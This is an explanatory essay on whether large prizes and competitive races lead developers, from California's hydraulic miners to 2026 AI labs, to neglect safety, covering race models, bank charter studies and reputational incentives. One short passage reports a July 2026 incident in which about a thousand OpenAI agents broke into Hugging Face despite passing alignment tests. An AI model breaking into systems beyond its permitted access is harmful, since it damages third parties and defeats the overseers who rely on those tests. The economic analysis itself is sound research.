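# Gold rushes in technology markets and developers' safety priorities: the argument and its tests

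## What a gold rush is and how it could affect safety

A gold rush is a period in which the expected prizes in a new market rise sharply and many entrants hurry to claim them. The prize is whatever a developer expects to gain by succeeding or arriving first, such as profit, market share, a higher valuation or recognition. Critics of technology companies, and lately of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, argue that gold rushes are bad for safety because a developer in a hurry will skimp on finding and preventing harm. Others reply that the hope of profit makes companies careful, or that the size of the prize matters less than the rules of the contest.

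### California, 1848 to 1893

James Marshall found gold at Sutter's Mill in California on January 24, 1848. By June, an estimated four to five thousand people were mining, a very large share of the territory's adult men. About 300,000 people came over the following years. Most of the early miners worked alone or in small partnerships, washing gravel from river bottoms. Under their own local customs, a claim belonged to whoever occupied and worked it. Early arrivals therefore had a first-mover advantage, meaning that they gained more by arriving before their rivals than they would have by arriving at the same time or later.

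Clay and Jones (2008), in *Migrating to Riches*, used census records from 1850 and 1852 and found that the economic gains for miners were generally small or even zero. People had crossed a continent because they expected to get rich, but those expectations were a poor guide to what they gained.

The worst damage to outsiders came later, from hydraulic mining, which miners in the Sierra Nevada foothills invented in 1853. They used a high-pressure jet of water to tear down banks of gold-bearing gravel and wash the gravel through sluices. Early nozzles were no more than an inch wide. By the 1880s a single eight-inch nozzle at the North Bloomfield mine threw 185,000 cubic feet of water an hour, and the company ran several, often day and night under electric light. The leftover rock, gravel and sand went into the Yuba River. James and Monohan (2019), in *Nineteenth Century Hydraulic Mining in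 the Sierra Nevada*, cite a classic survey's estimate of more than a billion cubic meters of sediment over 31 years. The sediment first reached the Sacramento Valley in the great flood of 1862, nine years after hydraulic mining was invented.

*Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co*, the 1884 opinion of the Circuit Court, D. California that ended the practice, describes the damage to the valley. Debris buried more than 15,000 acres of some of the best farmland in the state. It filled the bed of the lower Yuba 25 feet deep or more, until for miles the river ran above the fields on either side, held back only by levees. A former state senator named Teegarden lost 1,200 of his 1,275 acres under three to five feet of sand, and nobody compensated him. In and around Marysville, the levee tax alone sometimes reached 6 percent of a property's assessed value.

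Economists would call this a safety externality, the part of the possible harm that falls on people other than the developer who caused it. In California nearly all of the harm fell on others, and the Circuit Court explained why. A farmer who wanted damages would have had to sue hundreds or perhaps thousands of miners one at a time, and he could have won only nominal sums because he could not have traced any particular sand to any particular mine. A developer's stake at risk is what it would itself lose if its product did serious harm: existing business, reputation and damages owed. Because farmers could recover so little, the miners' stake was small. The companies did make some safety effort, meaning time, money and staff spent on finding and preventing harm, including delay for testing. They paid most of the $86,000 bill for one levee, and North Bloomfield built a 50-foot dam to catch its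 debris. When the dam filled up, the company did not raise it, and the debris went over the top.

In 1882 a wheat farmer, Edwards Woodruff, sued on behalf of himself and his neighbors, according to the National Archives' *North Bloomfield Hydraulic Mining Environmental Case*. Judge Lorenzo Sawyer wrote that he had looked "with painful anxiety" for a remedy short of a ban. But engineers disagreed about whether any dam would hold, and the dams the state had already built for more than $500,000 had failed. Sawyer refused to weigh the value of the mines against the value of the farms, and issued a perpetual injunction. This in effect shut down a hugely lucrative industry, according to Legal Planet's *The First Federal Environmental Law Decision* (2011). North Bloomfield kept discharging debris, and Sawyer fined it $1,500 for contempt.

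Nine years later, and forty years after hydraulic mining was invented, Congress passed a less blunt measure, the Caminetti Act. Under the Act, a federal commission inspected the structures that miners built to hold back sediment and issued licenses for specific volumes of it (Nakamura et al., 2018). This was a common rule, meaning a limit on speed or a minimum of safety effort that binds every competitor at once.

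California is a better example of a safety externality than of a race. By the 1880s the companies that Woodruff sued controlled most of the working mines on the richest ridge in the state, with some 600 million cubic yards of gravel still to wash, and no rival could take that gravel from them. A single company that owned every mine on the Yuba would have had much the same reason to dump its waste in the river. In the argument about competition, a developer cuts corners when it puts less effort into safety than it would if it had no rivals. It is not obvious that the hydraulic miners did that. It would take further evidence to use the gold rush as a warning about hurry as well as about cheap disposal.

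### The size of the prize in AI

Two figures appear often in the AI version of the argument, and both should be treated with caution. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, published by the news site Axios on September 22, wrote that more than $7 trillion would go into scaling AI over the next five years. She also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, were preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations. She suggests that with that much money at stake, safety may always come second.

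The $7 trillion comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) started from Wall Street's estimates of the chipmaker Nvidia's future sales and worked out what data centers and power supply those chips would require. Their baseline totals about $7.6 trillion over six calendar years, not five, with annual spending rising from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. They call it a scenario, "not a forecast of future spending," and a change in how long chips stay useful could by itself move the total by hundreds of billions of dollars. The sums are enormous by either estimate Goldman Sachs has published. In August, its *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gave a higher figure for 2026 than the scenario did.

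But spending is a cost, so it shows how much money is available and how much investors must hope to earn back, not what a developer stands to win. Valuations are a closer measure of that, since a share's price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn, and in 2026 those expectations changed a great deal. In June OpenAI was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In August six of Anthropic's backers expected it to list in October at $2 trillion, or 43 times its last disclosed revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave safety work as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

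Anthropic went ahead with its IPO on November 19 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, making the company worth $2.01 trillion, and closed that day at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Within four trading sessions they had fallen below the offer price, a loss of nearly $500 billion in market value (Duprey, *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, 2026). On December 4 they closed at $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026), which valued the company at a little over $1.6 trillion.

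So the expected gain is very large, and it can shrink by a quarter in a week. A valuation doesn't measure how much of that gain depends on being first. If Anthropic would be worth nearly as much after reaching some milestone second as after reaching it first, then most of that $1.6 trillion gives it no reason to hurry.

### The argument as a chain

The case that gold rushes harm safety consists of four claims:

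1. The expected prize jumps.
2. Rivals enter, and speed becomes valuable.
3. Safety effort slows a developer down.
4. So safety effort falls below what developers themselves would prefer.

The jump in the prize is the easiest of these to check, and there is little doubt that it has happened in AI. Evidence against it would have to show that developers and their investors expected no unusual gains, or expected the gains to go to others, such as customers or chipmakers. Poor results afterward would not refute it, as the example of the California miners shows.

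Entry is also easy to observe, but entry alone does not make speed valuable. The value of speed depends on competitive pressure, which is how much a little more speed raises a developer's chance of winning, given what its rivals do. The pressure is high when two developers are nearly even. It is low when one is so far ahead that a month's delay would not hurt its chances, or so far behind that gaining a month would not help. The argument would be weaker if latecomers routinely earned as much as pioneers, or if developers ignored rivals' upcoming releases when setting their own release dates.

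Only some safety effort slows a developer down. Testing can find faults that would have annoyed customers anyway, and some customers will pay extra for a product they trust. A developer in a race has good reason to keep doing this work, because it helps to win. The argument concerns the remaining safety effort, which neither improves the product nor helps to sell it. If the developers that tested most also released as early and as often as everyone else, there would be little effort of this kind to worry about.

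The conclusion that rivalry is at fault is a stronger claim than it looks, because it implies that a developer would do more for safety if the rivalry eased. A developer that cared nothing for other people's losses would release the same untested product even without a rival, and its conduct would be a safety externality of the Californian sort. If rivalry is the cause, a developer's safety effort should rise when a close competitor drops out. The developer should also welcome a common rule, which would let it be careful without falling behind. If it fought a rule binding everyone equally, that would be evidence against the claim, unless it had good reason to think that some competitors, perhaps foreign ones, would escape the rule. Calls by AI executives for a collective slowdown therefore have some bearing on the question, although such calls are easy to make. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher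 who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that people at the AI companies have "conflicted feelings" and ask themselves whether they should stop. That fits the claim, but it is one critic's impression, and mixed feelings among staff need not change what a company does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that skipping a month of testing raises a developer's chance of arriving first by 5 percentage points and its chance of a serious accident by 1 point. If arriving first is worth $100 billion, skipping the month gains the developer $5 billion on average. If an accident would cost it $200 billion, skipping the month costs it $2 billion on average. The gain is larger, so the developer skips the month.

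If the prize were only $20 billion, the gain from skipping the month of testing would fall to $1 billion, and the developer would do the testing. The same would happen if the prize stayed at $100 billion but the nearest rival were further behind, so that the month added only 1 percentage point to the chance of winning. With the original numbers, if an accident would also do $1 trillion of damage to other people, skipping the month would cost them $10 billion on average, twice what the developer gains. The developer would still skip it unless a court or regulator made it pay. In economists' formal models of races, rivals also respond to one another, but the results depend mostly on the same quantities.

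### Three causes that arrive together

In the example, the size of the prize and the competitive pressure multiply each other, which is one reason people treat them as one cause. Money is a third cause, and the three lead to different predictions. A company can have plenty of money and no close rival, and two poor companies can race hard for a small prize.

| Suspected cause | Safety effort should fall when | Safety effort should recover when |
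|---|---|---|
| A large prize | expected gains rise, even if rivals are no more numerous and no closer | expected gains shrink |
| Strong competitive pressure | rivals draw level, even if the prize is small | one developer pulls far ahead, or a common rule binds them all |
| Plentiful money | investors fund almost anyone and check very little | funding dries up and investors ask harder questions |

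Having more money could easily make firms more careful, not less. Money pays for testers as well as chips, and a company that is running out of it may cut its safety team first. Only data can show whether firms are more careful when they are rich or when they are poor.

AI is a difficult test case because all three causes have grown at once. Anthropic's listing put a public price on its prospects and also raised roughly $79 billion for the company, which itself sold about 956 million of the shares. If Anthropic's safety effort changed over the next year, it would be hard to know whether the cause was the public price, the new money or something OpenAI did in the meantime. In other industries, researchers get around this problem with natural experiments, in which an outside change, such as a price shock or a tariff cut, lets them separate cause from coincidence. They can also run laboratory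 experiments in which they assign prizes and rivals to people.

There are three competing views. The first, which largely follows the chain, is that large prizes and close rivalry together lead firms to neglect safety. The second is that the prospect of profit makes firms careful, because a company with a valuable business has more to lose from an accident. The third is that the terms of the contest, such as what the runner-up receives and whether a common rule binds everyone, matter more than the size of the prize.

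## The view that large prizes and rivalry push safety aside

"It feels like a gold rush," the computer scientist Timnit Gebru told the Guardian about the AI industry in May 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's release. "In fact, it is a gold rush." Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when a paper she wrote about bias in AI led to her departure, and she later founded an independent research institute. According to Pringle's *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’* (2023), she said that without outside pressure, "companies are not just going to self-regulate," and that the public needs "something better than just a profit motive." She dismissed warnings about machines that think for themselves because she thought they distracted people from harms that companies were already doing for profit.

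A year later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies made a related charge in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the signers were from OpenAI, and six of the 13 signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight," and that the companies' own special forms of governance would not be enough to change this. Their main argument was that the companies know far more than anyone else about the risks of their systems and the quality of their safeguards, but in 2024 had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public.

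Neither Gebru nor the letter mentioned a race, and both complaints would apply to a monopolist with a valuable product. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has complained more about rivalry. In May 2023 he called the companies' race "a vicious circle" (Fortune, 2023). In a 2025 interview quoted by TechSpot, he said that competition between the leading labs "pushes them towards focusing on capability" at the expense of safety research. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, thinks this is true of every leading company because "the cost of falling behind is too high" (Benton, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have written that "arms races without restriction generally do not end well," in a passage quoted by the teaching site Ethics Unwrapped.

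Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), one of the letter's signatories, told senators in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing each other towards superintelligence," AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and that they plan to get there by automating AI research. The science of making such systems pursue the goals they are given is young, and the culture of technology companies favors moving fast. He thinks this combination makes the industry unusually likely to believe it has solved a problem when it has "just applied some duct tape that will fall off later."

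### How the pressure would reach a safety team

The simplest mechanism is that one company's release puts pressure on its rivals to release too. After users got Microsoft's Tay chatbot to repeat racist statements in 2016, large companies became reluctant to release their most advanced systems. Many observers believed that Google and Meta had tools as good as ChatGPT but were holding them back for fear of offense or liability, according to Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023). OpenAI, then a small company with much less to lose, released ChatGPT, and Google reportedly declared a "code red" to ship AI products more aggressively. This mechanism requires a rival but not a large prize, since two small firms in a modest market would also watch each other's launches. The Google episode doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry, though, because ChatGPT both gave Google a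 competitor and raised the expected prize by showing how many people wanted such a product.

A rival can affect what a developer releases as well as when. OpenAI built limits on abuse into its image generator Dall-E 2. A smaller rival, Stable Diffusion, then drew attention away from it with a similar service that had far fewer limits.

The belief that someone worse will win also requires only a rival, not a profit motive. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee, said that AI developers keep going partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are in a race with "other, less responsible AI developers" (Common Dreams). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). This belief most strongly motivates people who take the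 danger seriously, because the worse they think a careless winner would be, the more reason they have to hurry. Each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally, according to Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), but at most one of them can be right.

Investors can press a company for growth even when it has no rival. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. She also writes that they must outpace competitors and keep customers from moving to cheaper models that anyone can download, so her account combines pressure from investors with pressure from rivals. Pressure from rivals is stronger, because a company that spends an extra month on testing may lose the market to a close rival, whereas a monopolist would lose only about a month's profit. Mills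 doesn't cite any investor who asked for less testing.

Staff pay also depends on the size of the prize, not on rivalry. An employee who owns shares gains when the valuation rises, but may lose the shares by speaking out. The first demand in the 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* was that companies stop retaliating against critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit." In its coverage of the letter, Quartz reported that OpenAI staff who refused to sign strict confidentiality agreements lost their equity. As the valuation rises, employees risk losing more money if they tell outsiders that testing was poor, though this doesn't directly lead anyone to do less testing. But employees with valuable shares also have a reason to prevent an accident that would make those shares worthless.

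Companies may also promote the people who ship products. That could happen even with a modest prize and no rival, because managers see launches but not avoided accidents. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Bengio makes a claim about priorities when he writes that safety work at the companies sometimes conflicts with "their main goal of making the next model easier to ship." Neither he nor the signatories of the letter describe anyone whose career suffered because they were careful.

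Safety teams may also lose disputes over computing power, because they need the same chips as the teams training the next model. A larger prize makes those chips more valuable for training, and a close rival makes it more important to have them soon. Plentiful money should ease the shortage, unless there are no more chips to buy. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. He proposed cutting this to, for example, 10 percent, which would free capacity for safety research, useful products and lower prices. The estimates do not show that any safety team was refused chips.

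### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the argument about rivalry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.

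The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, two things happen:

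- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. That costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and the probability of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, they choose total safety. With full enmity and *µ* = 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

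The teams end up worse off than they need to be. In the two-team case with a 50 percent risk, each team gets an average payoff of 0.25. If both chose total safety, each would win half the time without any disaster and get 0.5. But a team that chose total safety alone would win only one race in eight, so its payoff would fall to 0.125, and the risk of disaster would fall only from 50 to 44 percent. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), Bengio rejected the companies' claim to be trapped: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." In the model, each team can slow down, but doing so alone reduces its own payoff and lowers the risk only slightly, while an agreement would help everyone.

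Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp on safety and strong ones are more careful. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader always wins, and its safety depends on the size of its lead. If the leader's safety is *s* and its lead is ∆, the second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to *s* − ∆. That would give it a payoff of *s* − ∆, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is no higher than ∆/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, and both teams take almost no precautions when their capabilities are nearly equal.

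The following probabilities of disaster come from putting *µ* = 2 into their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is always safest in the model, which challenges the hope that openness will calm a race. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have proposed that the United States and China prevent racing by adopting what Lawfare calls "tremendous transparency" about AI research. In the model, transparency without an agreement would make matters worse. That doesn't refute the proposal, because transparency may make an agreement possible, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can undermine trust.

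More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The one exception is that extra teams make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. At *µ* = 5 and an enmity of one half, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

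The size of the prize does not directly affect these results. Armstrong and colleagues set the value of success at 1 and of disaster at 0, so prizes of $1 billion and $1 trillion give the same results. Their formal argument supports the claim that rivalry is dangerous, but it does not settle whether gold rushes are dangerous.

The size of the prize can still affect the risk through enmity, although the paper does not discuss this. Suppose success is worth *V* to a developer, a disaster would cost it *L*, and it gets nothing if a rival succeeds. On a scale where disaster is 0 and success is 1, enmity then equals *V*/(*V* + *L*). If the prize is as large as the possible loss, enmity is 0.5. If the prize is nine times as large, enmity is 0.9, and in the two-team example with *µ* = 1 the risk of disaster rises from zero to 44 percent. Making the prize ninety-nine times the loss adds only about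 5 percentage points. For a developer with nothing to lose, enmity is 1 however small the prize is. A larger prize therefore raises the risk most when it starts to exceed the developer's own possible loss, and much less after that.

### When unsafe behavior spreads

Teams in the Armstrong model calculate their best choice. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assumed instead that developers copy whoever is doing well. They simulated 100 developers who race each other in pairs. Each round of a race brings in a small income, which the two developers share, and finishing first brings a large prize.

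In every round, a player acts either SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE player pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE player pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. But a player who is always UNSAFE has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. In each round, others may also discover its unsafe conduct, in which case it earns nothing from that round. Some players are always SAFE, some are always UNSAFE, and others start SAFE and then copy their opponent's previous move.

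When the prize is large compared with the income from the rounds, the outcome depends on two conditions. The first is whether *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, in which case safety is better for the players as a group. Two UNSAFE players finish *s* times as fast as two SAFE ones, so they earn *s* times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*.

The second condition concerns which behavior spreads. A SAFE player wins half the prize against another SAFE player and nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE player wins the whole prize against a SAFE player and half against another UNSAFE one. Across both matchups, the UNSAFE player wins three times as much, and wins it *s* times as fast. SAFE behavior therefore spreads only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), a much higher threshold than in the first condition.

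If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk of disaster is above 78 percent, developers are careful without encouragement. When it is between 33 and 78 percent, they would all do better if everyone were careful, but UNSAFE behavior takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and they think regulation helps in a short race only there. With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where developers are careful on their own disappears, because a single UNSAFE player is enough to beat all the SAFE ones.

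Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when the risk is below 33 percent. That conclusion depends on their definition of welfare as the average payoff to the racers. The thresholds for short races stayed the same when they assumed that other racers share the losses from a disaster, but they did not count losses to people outside the race, like the farmers below the California mines. If those losses were large, a risk well below 33 percent would be too high.

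The size of the prize matters up to a point. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and each round brings in 4. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the ordinary income, and UNSAFE behavior dominates when the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round, and SAFE players and copiers dominate instead. Since the results depend on the prize divided by the number of rounds, making the prize a hundred times larger has much the same effect as making the race a hundred times shorter. Once the prize far exceeds everything else, neither threshold depends on it, so increasing it further changes nothing.

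The best theoretical support for the gold-rush argument in either model is the finding that a jump in the expected prize can turn a patient industry into a reckless one, even if the number of rivals stays the same. This result requires at least one rival and assumes that companies imitate one another much as the simulated players do. Only experiments and industry data can check that assumption.

### When safety makes a developer faster

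In both models, a developer gives up some speed to be safe, but testing that also improves the product doesn't involve this tradeoff. When Meta released Galactica, an AI model for scientific research, in November 2022, scholars criticized its unreliable answers so heavily that the company took it down after three days, so the early launch gained Meta very little. Han and colleagues concede that they left out such setbacks. They write that the discovery of unsafe work or a loss of public trust could add rounds to the race.

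In Han and colleagues' model, the dilemma would vanish if careful developers were faster overall, because the SAFE player would win. But if skipping precautions makes a developer even 1 percent faster, the thresholds become 1 and 67 percent, and the dilemma zone is wider than before. The players are otherwise identical, so the smallest advantage wins the whole prize. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams choose to be safe when skimping adds little to their scores, because it rarely changes who wins. Their assumption is more realistic for companies that differ a lot in talent, data and chips. For two companies that are almost level, Han and colleagues' model may be closer to the truth.

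Kokotajlo worries that companies will do the safety work that pays for itself and think they have finished. His example is the July 2026 attack in which about a thousand OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had apparently gone through some alignment training, meant to make them pursue the goals people gave them, and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests.

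There is still disagreement about how much of developers' safety work protects against faults that customers would never notice, or would notice only after the race was over. A developer that expects the race to last ten years has good reason to fix a fault that would slow it down in the third year, but one that expects to win or lose within a year has much less.

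## The view that the prospect of profit makes firms careful

A company that expects to earn large profits for many years has a lot to lose by hurting its customers. Adam Smith used a version of this idea in 1776 when he argued that goldsmiths and jewelers earned more than other workers of equal or greater skill because people trusted them with precious metals. If the idea applies to technology companies, a jump in expected profits should make them more careful, whereas critics of gold rushes fear the opposite.

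### Future profit as a hostage

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the fear of losing future business is enough to keep a firm honest. Their model excludes every other reason for good behavior, so no court enforces a firm's promises and its managers place no value on honesty. Customers cannot tell before buying whether a product is any better than a basic version, so a firm can charge the high-quality price, deliver the basic version and keep the difference. But customers talk to one another, so by the next period they all know what the firm did and none of them will pay it for high quality again.

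Call the firm's profit from a period of honest business *H*, its profit from a single period of cheating *C*, and the interest rate *r*. Honest profits continue forever, so they are worth *H*/*r* today. The profit from cheating comes only once, at the end of the period, and is worth *C*/(1 + *r*). The firm therefore stays honest if

*C*/*H* < (1 + *r*)/*r*

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year honestly and discounts the future at 10 percent a year. Its future profits are worth $100 million today, and it will stay honest unless a year of cheating would bring in more than $110 million. A firm desperate for cash might discount the future at 50 percent. The same profits would then be worth only $20 million to it, and anything over $30 million would tempt it to cheat.

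If competition pushes the price down until it just covers costs, *H* is zero and the firm always cheats, even though everyone will find out. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for high quality, so nobody supplies it. Customers can get high quality only by paying more than it costs to produce, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra amount to "protection money."

This also works in a competitive market. In the model, other firms compete for the extra profit by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive sign. Each firm ends up earning only a normal return, but if it cheated, it would lose the money it had sunk into its name. Klein and Leffler call this investment a "hostage."

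A gold rush can strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to be careful. If the firm in the example expects its profits to grow by 5 percent a year, they are worth $200 million today, and the gain from cheating has to be twice as large to tempt it. But a boom also brings in many new customers who know nothing of a firm's past conduct, which makes cheating more profitable. The expected length of the boom matters too. If everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, it will cheat on that sale, so customers won't pay for quality then. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating on the sale before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. A developer that expects a race to end within a few years is in a similar position, although the incentive to be careful can survive if nobody knows the date.

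A high expected profit can restrain a firm from cheating, but a strong rival weakens that restraint by making the profit less likely to last. Suppose that profits are flat again, but that each year after the first there is a 30 percent chance that a competitor takes the firm's business for good, however well the firm behaves. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the firm's future profits are worth $25 million instead of $100 million, and it will cheat for anything over $27.5 million.

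### When banks had less to lose

Banking offers a test of this view. For decades American banks paid a fixed rate for deposit insurance, however risky their loans were. A bank could take risks with insured deposits, keep the profits if it succeeded, and leave much of the loss to the insurer if it failed. Yet the system worked well for most of its first fifty years, and major problems appeared only in the early 1980s.

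A bank that fails can lose its license, or charter, so a valuable charter gives it a reason not to gamble. According to *Sources of Bank Charter Values*, charters are valuable when there is something special about what banks do and entry by competitors is limited. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the hypothesis that growing competition made charters less valuable, and that banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital to absorb losses. An earlier version of the study (1988) covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Charter values fell as risk rose, but both changes could have had some other cause, such as the unstable interest rates of those years.

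Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, had a better way to separate cause from coincidence. For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. They lifted these bans in the 1980s and 1990s, at different times and for different partners. Because banks tend to expand near their headquarters, if California admitted banks from Arizona, banks in southern California would face more new competition than banks in the north. Jiang and colleagues could therefore compare banks in the same state and year, using data on 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised both the volatility of a bank's shares and the losses on their worst days by about 50 percent. Competition also reduced profits and charter values, as Keeley's explanation requires.

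Share prices are an imperfect measure of recklessness, because new competitors make a bank's profits less certain even if its lending doesn't change. But banks also changed their behavior by lending more to new customers, whom they knew less well, and earning more of their income from business other than lending. On the other side, Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same wave of deregulation reduced bad loans, and a theory that competition makes banks safer because lower interest rates attract safer borrowers.

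A more valuable charter doesn't always make a bank more careful. In *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, Furlong and Kwan (2005) studied American banks from 1986 to 2003. Charter values restrained risk in the earlier years, when they were low on average, but restrained it less in the later years, after they had risen substantially. Furlong and Kwan think stricter capital rules, closer supervision and more watchful investors were by then providing much of the restraint. If so, the fear of losing future profits matters most where little else restrains a firm.

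### Profits already secured and profits still to win

Whether a high valuation makes a developer careful depends heavily on how much of that value it already owns. A bank already owned its charter, but a developer in a race may not yet own most of what investors think it is worth. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, skipping a month of testing raises a developer's chance of arriving first by 5 percentage points and its chance of a serious accident by 1 point. Suppose the developer is worth $1.6 trillion, about as much as Anthropic in early December 2026, and that a serious accident would destroy it.

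If the developer would keep nearly all of its $1.6 trillion value after coming second, and coming first would add only $100 billion, skipping the month of testing gains it $5 billion on average and costs it $16 billion, so it does the testing. If the whole $1.6 trillion depends on coming first, skipping the month gains it $80 billion and costs it at most $16 billion, so it skips the testing, even though its share price is the same in both cases.

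Google's reluctance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT fits the first case, because Google had an enormous existing business to protect. AI companies should grow more careful as they sign up paying customers, since more of their value should then be secure, although it will not be very secure if those customers can quickly switch to a better model.

### The commercial case for safe AI

The hopeful argument about AI starts with business customers. A bank that uses an AI model to handle payments suffers directly when the model makes things up, so it should be willing to pay more for one that doesn't. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that unreliability is probably slowing AI adoption in high-stakes work such as core financial services, and that a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over competitors. Trout works for a company that insures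 AI products, and so has a stake in the subject.

Some alignment work also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model more likely to do what its users want, which is a safety goal, and also makes a chatbot pleasant and useful enough to sell. Companies have refined the method extensively without anyone forcing them to.

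Anthropic also hopes to start what it calls a "race to the top," in which a leading developer shows that a safe model can sell, and customers, recruits and governments then expect safe models from its rivals. There has been some imitation. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to the dangerous abilities of its models, and within about eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies. But governments were asking for such policies at the time, and publishing one costs a company much less than delaying a model's release.

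Anthropic's strategy also requires it to remain among the leading developers. If developers copy whoever is doing well, as in Han and colleagues' simulations, a company that loses its lead by being careful gives its rivals a reason not to be careful. To remain worth copying, Anthropic may have to release models as quickly as its rivals do.

### What customers and courts can see

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the conditions under which companies profit from being careful. A company must know how dangerous its product is and expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time. Its customers must also know how dangerous the product is, prefer safer products and act on that preference. When these conditions hold, unsafe products sell for less, and accidents damage the company's reputation and lead to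 lawsuits and regulation.

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI, thought that these incentives were weaker in AI than in most industries. They asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, industry standards, lawsuits and customers together make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of the harm they do. Drug companies are therefore poor evidence that profit alone makes firms careful.

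Customers also need other firms to buy from. In Klein and Leffler's model, they punish a dishonest firm by switching to another. Askell and colleagues note that a company able to keep out all future competitors would probably have a weaker market incentive to be careful, though it would still have some. Either too little or too much competition can therefore weaken the incentive.

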